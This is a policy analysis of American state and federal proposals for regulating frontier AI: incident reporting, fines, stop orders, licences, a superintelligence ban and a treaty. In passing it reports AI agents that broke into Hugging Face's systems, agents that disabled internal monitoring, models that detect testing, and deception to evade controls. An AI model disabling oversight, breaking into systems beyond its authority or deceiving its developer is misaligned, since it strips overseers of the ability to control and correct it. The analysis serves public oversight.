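| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, for models developed or used in New York | Similar, but file a disclosure statement and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None in the Act |
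| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | Similar to New York's, with annual audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None in the Act |
| California SB 813 | AI risks generally | Auditors that seek state designation | Meet the state's criteria and report annually | Loss of designation | None |
| California AB 1405 | No catastrophe threshold | AI auditors | Register from 2029 and remain independent | Removal from the registry and referral for enforcement | None |

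### A billion-dollar harm and a million-dollar fine

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, one thousandth of the $1 billion in property damage in its definition of a catastrophe. A developer would need to commit 1,000 violations in California, or 334 in New York or Illinois, before its fines could reach $1 billion.

However, the fines are for breaking rules on matters such as disclosure. All three laws leave other legal duties in place, so a developer that caused a catastrophe could also face claims from the victims. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the fines are high enough to make developers comply with the rules.

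Suppose a developer with annual sales of $50 billion could avoid a delay costing $100 million by hiding an incident. In California, the maximum fine for that violation is $1 million, so the developer would save money even if it were certain to pay it. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, so even a one in ten chance of paying it would cost $150 million on average, more than the delay.

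Developers have other reasons to comply. Investors might sue a company that misled them, and customers might leave. The new statutes also give directors of Delaware companies a specific law to monitor compliance with, which may motivate a very large company more than the fines do.

The American definitions have no grades above their threshold, unlike aviation's failure categories. An accident that killed 51 people would lead to the same duties and the same maximum fine per violation as one that killed all 8 billion people on Earth.

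Legislators in California and New York endorsed the idea of matching care to severity. In the findings of both laws, they wrote that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This is close to the second premise of the argument from severity, but findings explain a law's purpose and don't impose a duty. The legislators also did not specify how much more care developers should take over worse risks.

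A low threshold is useful for preventing civilisation-scale harm because smaller disasters might lead to it. If a law covered only extinction, developers would have no duty to assess those disasters. A definition that starts at 50 people should make them examine a much wider range of dangers.

### Incidents that may go unreported

The rules on reporting incidents partly undo this advantage. In all three states, a critical safety incident includes death or injury after unauthorised access to a model's weights or from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

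The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is not known to have killed or injured anyone, and it probably did far less than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI would therefore have had to report it under SB 53 only if the agents had deceived the company in the way the law specifies, and its lawyers could dispute each part of that definition. OpenAI is more likely to have had to report the agents that disabled monitoring inside the company. Many of the more than 80 incidents that OpenAI acknowledged to California's investigators may not have been reportable.

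The AI Act sets a lower threshold, counting a single death, serious harm to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident. The code of practice adds serious breaches of a model's cybersecurity. American legislators could adopt a similar rule without giving anyone the power to stop a model. For example, requiring companies to report every unauthorised break-in by an AI agent would cost little and create a record of near misses, which can reveal a weakness before anyone dies.

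### Enforcement so far

Only SB 53 and the European rules were in force during 2026, so there has been little time for enforcement. No fine under either had been publicly reported by early December. When last reported, the Commission had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic and was still deciding whether to open formal investigations. The Commission can fine a developer solely for giving it incorrect or misleading information.

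California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, probably in part because they offer stronger remedies. Under those laws, a judge can order a company to change its practices, whereas SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a fine for breaches of its safety rules. He might still be able to use a breach of SB 53 in an unfair-competition case, because the unfair-competition law covers unlawful business practices in general.

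Private citizens can't sue under the three states' rules on frameworks and incident reports. Only each state's attorney general can seek the main fines, so enforcement depends heavily on one elected official, the kind of concentration Zephyr Teachout warns against.

### Britain and China

Britain has no comparable law. Labour promised binding rules in its 2024 manifesto for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but more than two years after it won the election, Parliament had passed none. The government's AI Security Institute has considerable technical expertise and tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, but it can't insist on access to a model or block its release.

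China regulates generative AI mainly when companies offer it to the public. Its interim measures, in force since August 2023, require services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can suspend a service after a serious breach, which is a stronger power over products than SB 53, RAISE or SB 315 provides. The measures also call for graded supervision, but they don't define catastrophic harm, they focus heavily on political content, and they exempt research and development of systems that aren't offered to the public. They are therefore a poor precedent for controlling a dangerous model inside a laboratory.

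### Rejection or preparation

One explanation for the American pattern is that lawmakers considered the argument from severity and rejected it. SB 1047 would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. New York's original RAISE Act had a similar ban on deployment, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The final version, signed in March 2026, dropped the ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the maximum fines also fell, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

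An earlier draft of California's SB 53, analysed by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries and required audits from 2030. The enacted law has a lower threshold, so it covers more disasters, but it does not require audits.

Industry support for the laws also suggests that they require fairly little. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported, and it passed the House 110 to 0. But such support doesn't prove that the laws are weak, because companies that already publish safety frameworks may want their rivals to do so too.

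The objections that defeated stricter rules came from governors rather than legislatures. California's legislature passed SB 1047 and New York's passed the RAISE Act, both of which would have forbidden some releases before any harm had occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the RAISE Act. The law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King notes that she pressed for much lower penalties.

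The other explanation is that lawmakers are collecting the information they would need for stricter rules. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supported SB 1047, argued in *AI Safety Newsletter #63* that governments need developers to disclose their models' capabilities and how they manage catastrophic risk, so that officials can track the danger and respond. SB 53 requires annual reports on incidents and recommendations for updating its definitions. New York's new office and the Illinois emergency agency will also have to recommend any changes their laws need.

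The text of the laws supports this second explanation fairly well, but their reporting timetable is slow. California's first incident report is due by January 2027, New York's annual reports begin in January 2028, and Illinois' first is due by January 2029. All the reports will be anonymised and aggregated, so outsiders may be unable to tell which company had which problem. If legislators waited for the Illinois report and then took three years to set up an authority, as in the earlier example, the authority would open in 2032.

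The laws also contain no trigger rule that sets an agreed next step. SB 53 lets each developer define its own thresholds and decide how to respond when a model crosses them. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore remove a pledge to halt development, like the one Anthropic dropped in February 2026.

California's response to the summer's incidents doesn't settle which explanation is right. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, referred to "real threats to humanity" in his office's press release when Newsom signed the bill. According to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026), Newsom said that AI's "scale and potential consequences" demanded sustained action from every level of government. Their language suits a licence better than a voluntary scheme for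 auditors. But the legislature was already considering SB 813 and AB 1405 before the attack on Hugging Face, so the two laws are weak evidence of how lawmakers will respond to new information.

Legislators will have more chances to act in 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and that states may move faster than Congress. A federal bill under revision would override only state laws that are less strict than it is, so states could still add the power to stop a model.

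## Licences, stop orders and bans

None of the American state laws on frontier AI lets an official stop a dangerous model, but several proposals in Congress would. These proposals are good tests of the fourth premise of the argument from severity, that stronger oversight would lower the risk without unacceptable drawbacks, because most specify who could stop a developer and on what grounds.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

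Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Much of the bill resembles the state laws. A frontier developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and earned more than $50 million, would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit of whether it follows that framework. The very largest developers would also have to retain an outside verifier who could see unredacted records at any time, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Representative Lori Trahan. The Commerce Department would license the verifiers.

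A verifier would have to answer a harder question than an auditor in Illinois. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would accept a developer's precautions only if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, counting the probability and size of both. This is close to Learned Hand's comparison, but made before the harm instead of after it. Because size counts, a possible 8 billion deaths would count for more than a possible 51.

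But the verifier would need to know the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a model was expected to bring $100 billion in benefits but risked human extinction, valued as before at $8,000 trillion. The model would pass if the chance of extinction was 1 in 100,000 and fail if it was 1 in 50,000, and no existing test can distinguish between those two probabilities.

The bill's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The threshold for a catastrophe is the same as California's. The Secretary could start with a provisional order lasting at most 45 days, and could issue it without warning the developer if the danger was too urgent to wait. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making new findings.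 Defying an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the provisional order. The bill doesn't define the phrase. Federal contracting rules use it to mean enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not". No court could block a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. Judges could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

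This would let an official halt a model inside a developer's laboratory before anyone was hurt, which no ordinary oversight tool allows.

### Orders that need a judge or an accident

Anthropic has shared with members of Congress its own draft bill, which uses a similar threshold of harm but leaves the decision to a court. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of the model killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

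Baker Botts points out that no incident disclosed so far has caused harm on that scale. That wouldn't rule out an order, because the draft requires only a risk of such harm, and a smaller break-in could be evidence of that risk.

Requiring a judge's agreement protects developers from a hasty or vindictive official. Getting that agreement needn't take long, since American judges can issue temporary restraining orders within about a day in an emergency. The judge's lack of technical staff is a greater difficulty, because the developer would know most about the model. The draft partly addresses this by requiring outside evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

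A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began during such a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have covered it.

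### Public charters

The National AI Charter Act proposed by Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, would require every AI company to hold a public charter to operate, much as national banks do. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would decide on charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would decide on charters for smaller ones. Charters would need reapproval every ten years. Developers would have to show that high-risk systems are safe in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order a shutdown directly.

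Lina Khan supports the plan and compares it to the conditions that the banking, drug and nuclear industries already have to meet. But it's a framework, not yet a bill, and it doesn't define "AI company". It also goes far beyond catastrophic risk. It would give unions a seat on company boards, bar AI companies from search and social media, and require them to pay for copyrighted works. The severity of an AI catastrophe isn't a reason to adopt these measures, though they may be good ideas on other grounds.

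A bill Senator Josh Hawley proposed in September 2025 falls between an audit and a licence. It would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to an Energy Department testing programme and would fine those that refuse at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

### A ban on superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid some systems however careful the developer was. It would ban superintelligence, defined as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. It would also ban any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. All advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency had written rules and begun reviewing models. Individuals who broke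 the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution.

The sponsors present the pause partly as a way to hold companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and claims that none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. That claim is too harsh on OpenAI and Anthropic, which both held back work on new models in 2026, although neither was required to.

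A prosecutor under this law would need to prove only that a system met the definition, not that it was dangerous. This is an advantage if nobody can measure the danger in time, but it makes the wording of the definition much more important. Frontier models already outperform most people at many mental tasks, and a court might decide that these amount to "a broad range". Crowell & Moring mention other criteria in the bill, including the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation, which OpenAI's agents demonstrated in July. The permanent ban might cover models people already use, depending on how the criteria combine.

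Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, is planning a narrower bill. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement (designing more capable successors) until certain federal safeguards exist.

### A treaty

An American ban would not bind developers elsewhere, so Sanders and Casar also want the United States to seek international agreements. Andrea Miotti argued in Persuasion that countries could verify a worldwide ban on superintelligence because building it would require so much visible industry. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. Satellites can spot data centres that use as much power as a small city. Countries that signed a treaty would police their own developers and use sanctions, export controls and intelligence cooperation against any country that tried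 to build superintelligence outside it.

Satellites can show where a data centre is but not what it is computing, so inspectors would also need access to the machines or their records. Chips can also be hard to track. Lau and colleagues describe an American investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, for suspected smuggling. They also report that in November the Commerce Department had to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries. Miotti accepts that better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

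Miotti's main precedent is nuclear non-proliferation, since no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But 25 of those years passed before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The Biological Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, and the convention had no inspectors to find it.

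### Who has to prove what

The proposals differ most in whether the state has to show danger or the developer has to show safety.

| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers a restriction | Who has to prove what | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary, with later review by a court | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The state must show danger by "adequate evidence" | In a House committee, with a revision under way |
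| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A similar near-term risk from one of three causes | The state must show danger | Private draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A serious incident outside testing | The state must show that an incident occurred | In a House committee |
| National AI Charter Act | Congress or a new authority | Operating as an AI company, or releasing a high-risk system | The developer must show safety | Framework only |
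| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, with a new agency to enforce its ban | A system that meets the definition | The state must show that the system meets the definition | Introduced in both chambers |
| Treaty on superintelligence | Member states | An attempt to build it | Each state must let others check its compliance | Proposal by campaigners |

How much proof to demand depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let C be the cost of stopping a model that is actually safe, L the loss from allowing one that is dangerous, and *p* the probability that it is dangerous. If stopping the model would prevent the loss, the expected cost of stopping is lower when:

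*p* > C ÷ (C + L)

If allowing a dangerous model would cost as much as banning a safe one, a ban is justified once the probability of danger exceeds one half, the usual standard in a civil lawsuit. If allowing a dangerous model would cost $10 trillion and permanently banning a safe one would cost $500 billion, the threshold is about 5 percent. For a 45-day order that would cost $5 billion, it falls to about 1 in 2,000. The severity of the possible loss is therefore a good reason to allow temporary orders on fairly weak evidence, provided that 45 days is long enough to fix the fault or learn more about it.

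A heavy burden of proof can stop a regulator from acting even against a familiar danger. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a chemical already on the market posed an unreasonable risk and that no lighter restriction would be adequate. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, which was known to cause cancer, but a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in 1991. By the time Congress relaxed the test in 2016, the agency had used its power to restrict existing chemicals against only a handful of the roughly 60,000 on the market when the law began. The evidence against asbestos was far better than any a regulator is likely to have about loss of control of AI.

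Making the developer prove safety has the opposite problem. Drug companies can do this by giving a drug to thousands of people and counting the injuries, but an AI developer can't run a trial of whether a superintelligent system would escape. A statement from Geoffrey Hinton and others asks for more, a prohibition "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence will be safe. A developer could not meet that condition by itself, even with good evidence. A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the statement approvingly.

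Lawmakers could also split the burden of proof. The developer would have to produce the evidence, because it has the model and the records, and the state would have to persuade a judge or hearing officer that the evidence shows danger. If the developer refused to hand over test results, the judge or officer could assume they were bad. The FRONTIER Act is fairly close to this, since its verifiers can demand records and the Secretary has to justify the order.

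### Prospects after the November elections

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to start again.

The Democrats still can't enact strong oversight alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. In February the White House told Utah's legislature it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's AI bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes the bill as mainly requiring safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. An administration that objects to those requirements seems unlikely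 to accept licensing.

Stop orders have a better chance of becoming law, because the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act have sponsors from both parties. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also wants the government to be able to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. Lieu hopes to pass his bill before this Congress ends. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes when last reported.

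On 4 December the Associated Press found no clear consensus on what a final law would contain. Support for the ban proposed by Sanders and Casar was unclear when they announced it, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Bans and general licences probably won't come into force until there is another president or a much worse accident.

### Capture by incumbents

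Established companies can use a licensing system to keep out rivals. From 1938 to 1978, an American airline needed the Civil Aeronautics Board's permission to fly most routes between states, and the board admitted no new major carriers. Congress then removed the board's control over routes and fares but kept the separate system of safety certificates. Fares fell, and flying continued to get safer. A licence that covers only safety is therefore less open to capture than one that also controls who may compete, although a small company may still struggle to afford it.

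Jayapal's charters would be particularly exposed to favouritism, because Congress would vote on individual companies. In early nineteenth-century New York, each new bank needed its own charter from the legislature. Politicians gave charters to their allies, sometimes in return for bribes. In 1838 the state changed the law so that anyone who met fixed conditions could open a bank.

Stop orders don't create this barrier, because startups don't need anyone's permission. Developers are more likely to capture a stop-order law by keeping its powers weak. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* relays a Punchbowl report, based on unnamed sources, that three senior senators were close to an agreement on advanced AI until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic reportedly objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to seek injunctions, although it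 also pushed for mandatory risk disclosure.

If the report is right, a developer delayed a bill on its own oversight. But this isn't the kind of capture that David Sacks alleges, because Anthropic's framework would exempt most startups. It would apply only to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

### A state that controls the models

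Anthropic also had reason in 2026 to distrust executive power. Early that year the Defense Department designated it a "supply chain risk". Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation on 26 March (MLex, *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation*, 2026). Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, describes a July hearing on whether the designation punished Anthropic for constitutionally protected speech.

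In June the government used export controls to halt two of Anthropic's models after finding that users could get around the safeguards on one of them, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). Anthropic called the order disproportionate and warned that the same approach could halt every developer's new models. Just Security said it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic.

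A Tech Policy Press article argues that Congress should pass a law to limit this sort of discretion. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this. The federal government, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under the Act's procedure, which requires stated reasons and notice to Congress within three days. But an official could avoid the procedure by citing a different reason, such as espionage. The developer would also have to obey a provisional order for up to 45 days before it could ask a court for ordinary review.

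The philosopher Nick Bostrom explores how far such powers might have to go in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has not drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would happen if anyone could make an atomic bomb by heating sand in a microwave oven. Arresting people afterwards would be useless, because a few people in every large population would be willing to use one. Bostrom suggests that civilisation might then survive only with extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, so that the authorities could intervene before anyone finished a bomb.

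Bostrom doesn't claim the world is vulnerable in this way, and he acknowledges that surveillance on this scale could entrench a tyranny, which could itself be a civilisation-scale harm.

Overseeing frontier developers requires nothing like this while only a few companies can afford to train the strongest models. But training is getting cheaper, and a permanent ban on superintelligence would eventually have to apply to anyone with enough chips. An order against one named model, with an expiry date and review by a judge, gives a government much less power to abuse. The danger of tyranny therefore comes mainly from permanent bans, worldwide treaties and broad licences that a government can refuse for political reasons.

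### Development abroad

Strong oversight in one country could raise the risk, for example by pushing work towards less careful developers elsewhere. Suppose American companies do 80 percent of frontier development, with a danger of 1 per unit of work, and foreign companies do the other 20 percent, with a danger of 2 per unit. The total danger is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. A licence that halved the danger of American work would reduce the total to 0.8 if nobody moved. If a third of the American work moved abroad and became as dangerous as other foreign work, the total would return to 1.2, and if more than a third moved, the total would be higher than without the licence.

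Evidence from other industries suggests that less work would move abroad than companies claim. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed research on environmental rules in 2017 and found that strict rules had only a small effect on where companies built plants, compared with influences such as transport costs and access to workers. AI researchers can move more easily than a steelworks, although the data centres they depend on can't. A law can also cover any developer that sells to Americans, so a company that moved abroad could escape it only by giving up the American market.

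The danger is greater for a ban. A licensed developer can keep working where it is, but a developer determined to build superintelligence would have to leave. Even if nobody moved, foreign developers could catch up while American work was paused. A ban on superintelligence therefore depends much more on a treaty than an emergency order does, since an order might last only weeks and leave other companies free to continue.

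### Expertise and false assurance

Regulators may not understand the models they control. Amodei supports a government power to restrict dangerous technology, but The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026) reports that he considered the concern behind the June order vague and the result of a misunderstanding. He has an interest in saying so, but the FRONTIER Act would give a new office only 180 days to write its main rules, while it competed for staff with some of the best-paying companies in the world.

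Governments can build expertise if they pay for it. Britain's AI Security Institute has hired researchers from leading laboratories, and America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had nearly 3,000 staff to oversee fewer than 100 power reactors and other uses of radioactive material. A licensing authority would need experts all the time because it would have to judge every applicant. An authority that could only issue stop orders would make far fewer decisions, but it might have only days to make one, so it would need to hire experts before an emergency.

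Even an expert authority can approve something dangerous, and its approval may then make people less careful. American regulators approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. David Graham of the Food and Drug Administration and his colleagues later estimated that it had probably caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Doctors prescribed it so widely partly because it had passed an official review. The danger is greater for AI because models can sometimes detect when they are being tested.

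The FRONTIER Act would weaken one protection against careless approval, the threat of being sued. Victims of a catastrophe or their families could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. In return, the Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had checked turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Few organisations would verify frontier models if one mistake could bankrupt them, so there is a practical reason for the immunity, but losing a licence is a mild penalty for missing a catastrophe.

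False assurance is mainly a danger with licences and approvals. Stop orders and bans don't certify any model as safe, although the public might wrongly assume that a model is safe if nobody has stopped it.

### Lost benefits

Nuclear power is the best-studied case of safety measures that led to deaths. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany closed almost half of its reactors within months and decided to phase out the rest. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power plant data to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power. The phase-out cost about $12 billion a year, and more than 70 percent of this came from roughly 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. In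 the version published in 2022, they lowered the total to between 3 and 8 billion euros a year, with deaths still accounting for most of it.

They concluded that policymakers would have had to overestimate the risk or cost of nuclear accidents considerably to think the phase-out worthwhile. Temporary safety shutdowns can have similar effects to Germany's ban. Edson Severnini (2017) studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company that shut two large nuclear plants in 1985 during a period of stricter inspections. Coal plants replaced nearly all the lost electricity. Pollution rose around them, and babies in the worst affected areas appear to have weighed about 134 grams less at birth on average.

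Licensing rules can also make new reactors too expensive to build, but their share of the cost is harder to measure. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that the cost of an American reactor's containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, partly because of safety rules and partly because of poor productivity on building sites.

The nuclear studies show why it matters to count the people a precaution harms, who are often harder to identify than victims of an accident. But their conclusion doesn't transfer directly to AI. Coal was known to kill people and the worst nuclear accidents have done limited harm, so the comparison favoured keeping the reactors. Strong oversight of AI that cost as much as the nuclear precaution, $12 billion a year including the value of lives lost through delay, would be worthwhile if it reduced the annual probability of extinction by more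 than about 1 in 670,000.

People could lose far more than that under a general ban, because they would give up everything the forbidden systems might have discovered. They would lose much less from a 45-day order against one model, since customers could usually keep using older models or a competitor's. The losses from the Sanders-Casar pause are the hardest to predict because it has no end date. It would continue until the new agency had clear rules and a working process for reviewing models. A president who opposed AI could therefore prolong it by understaffing the agency, and one who wanted to end it quickly could have the agency adopt weak rules.
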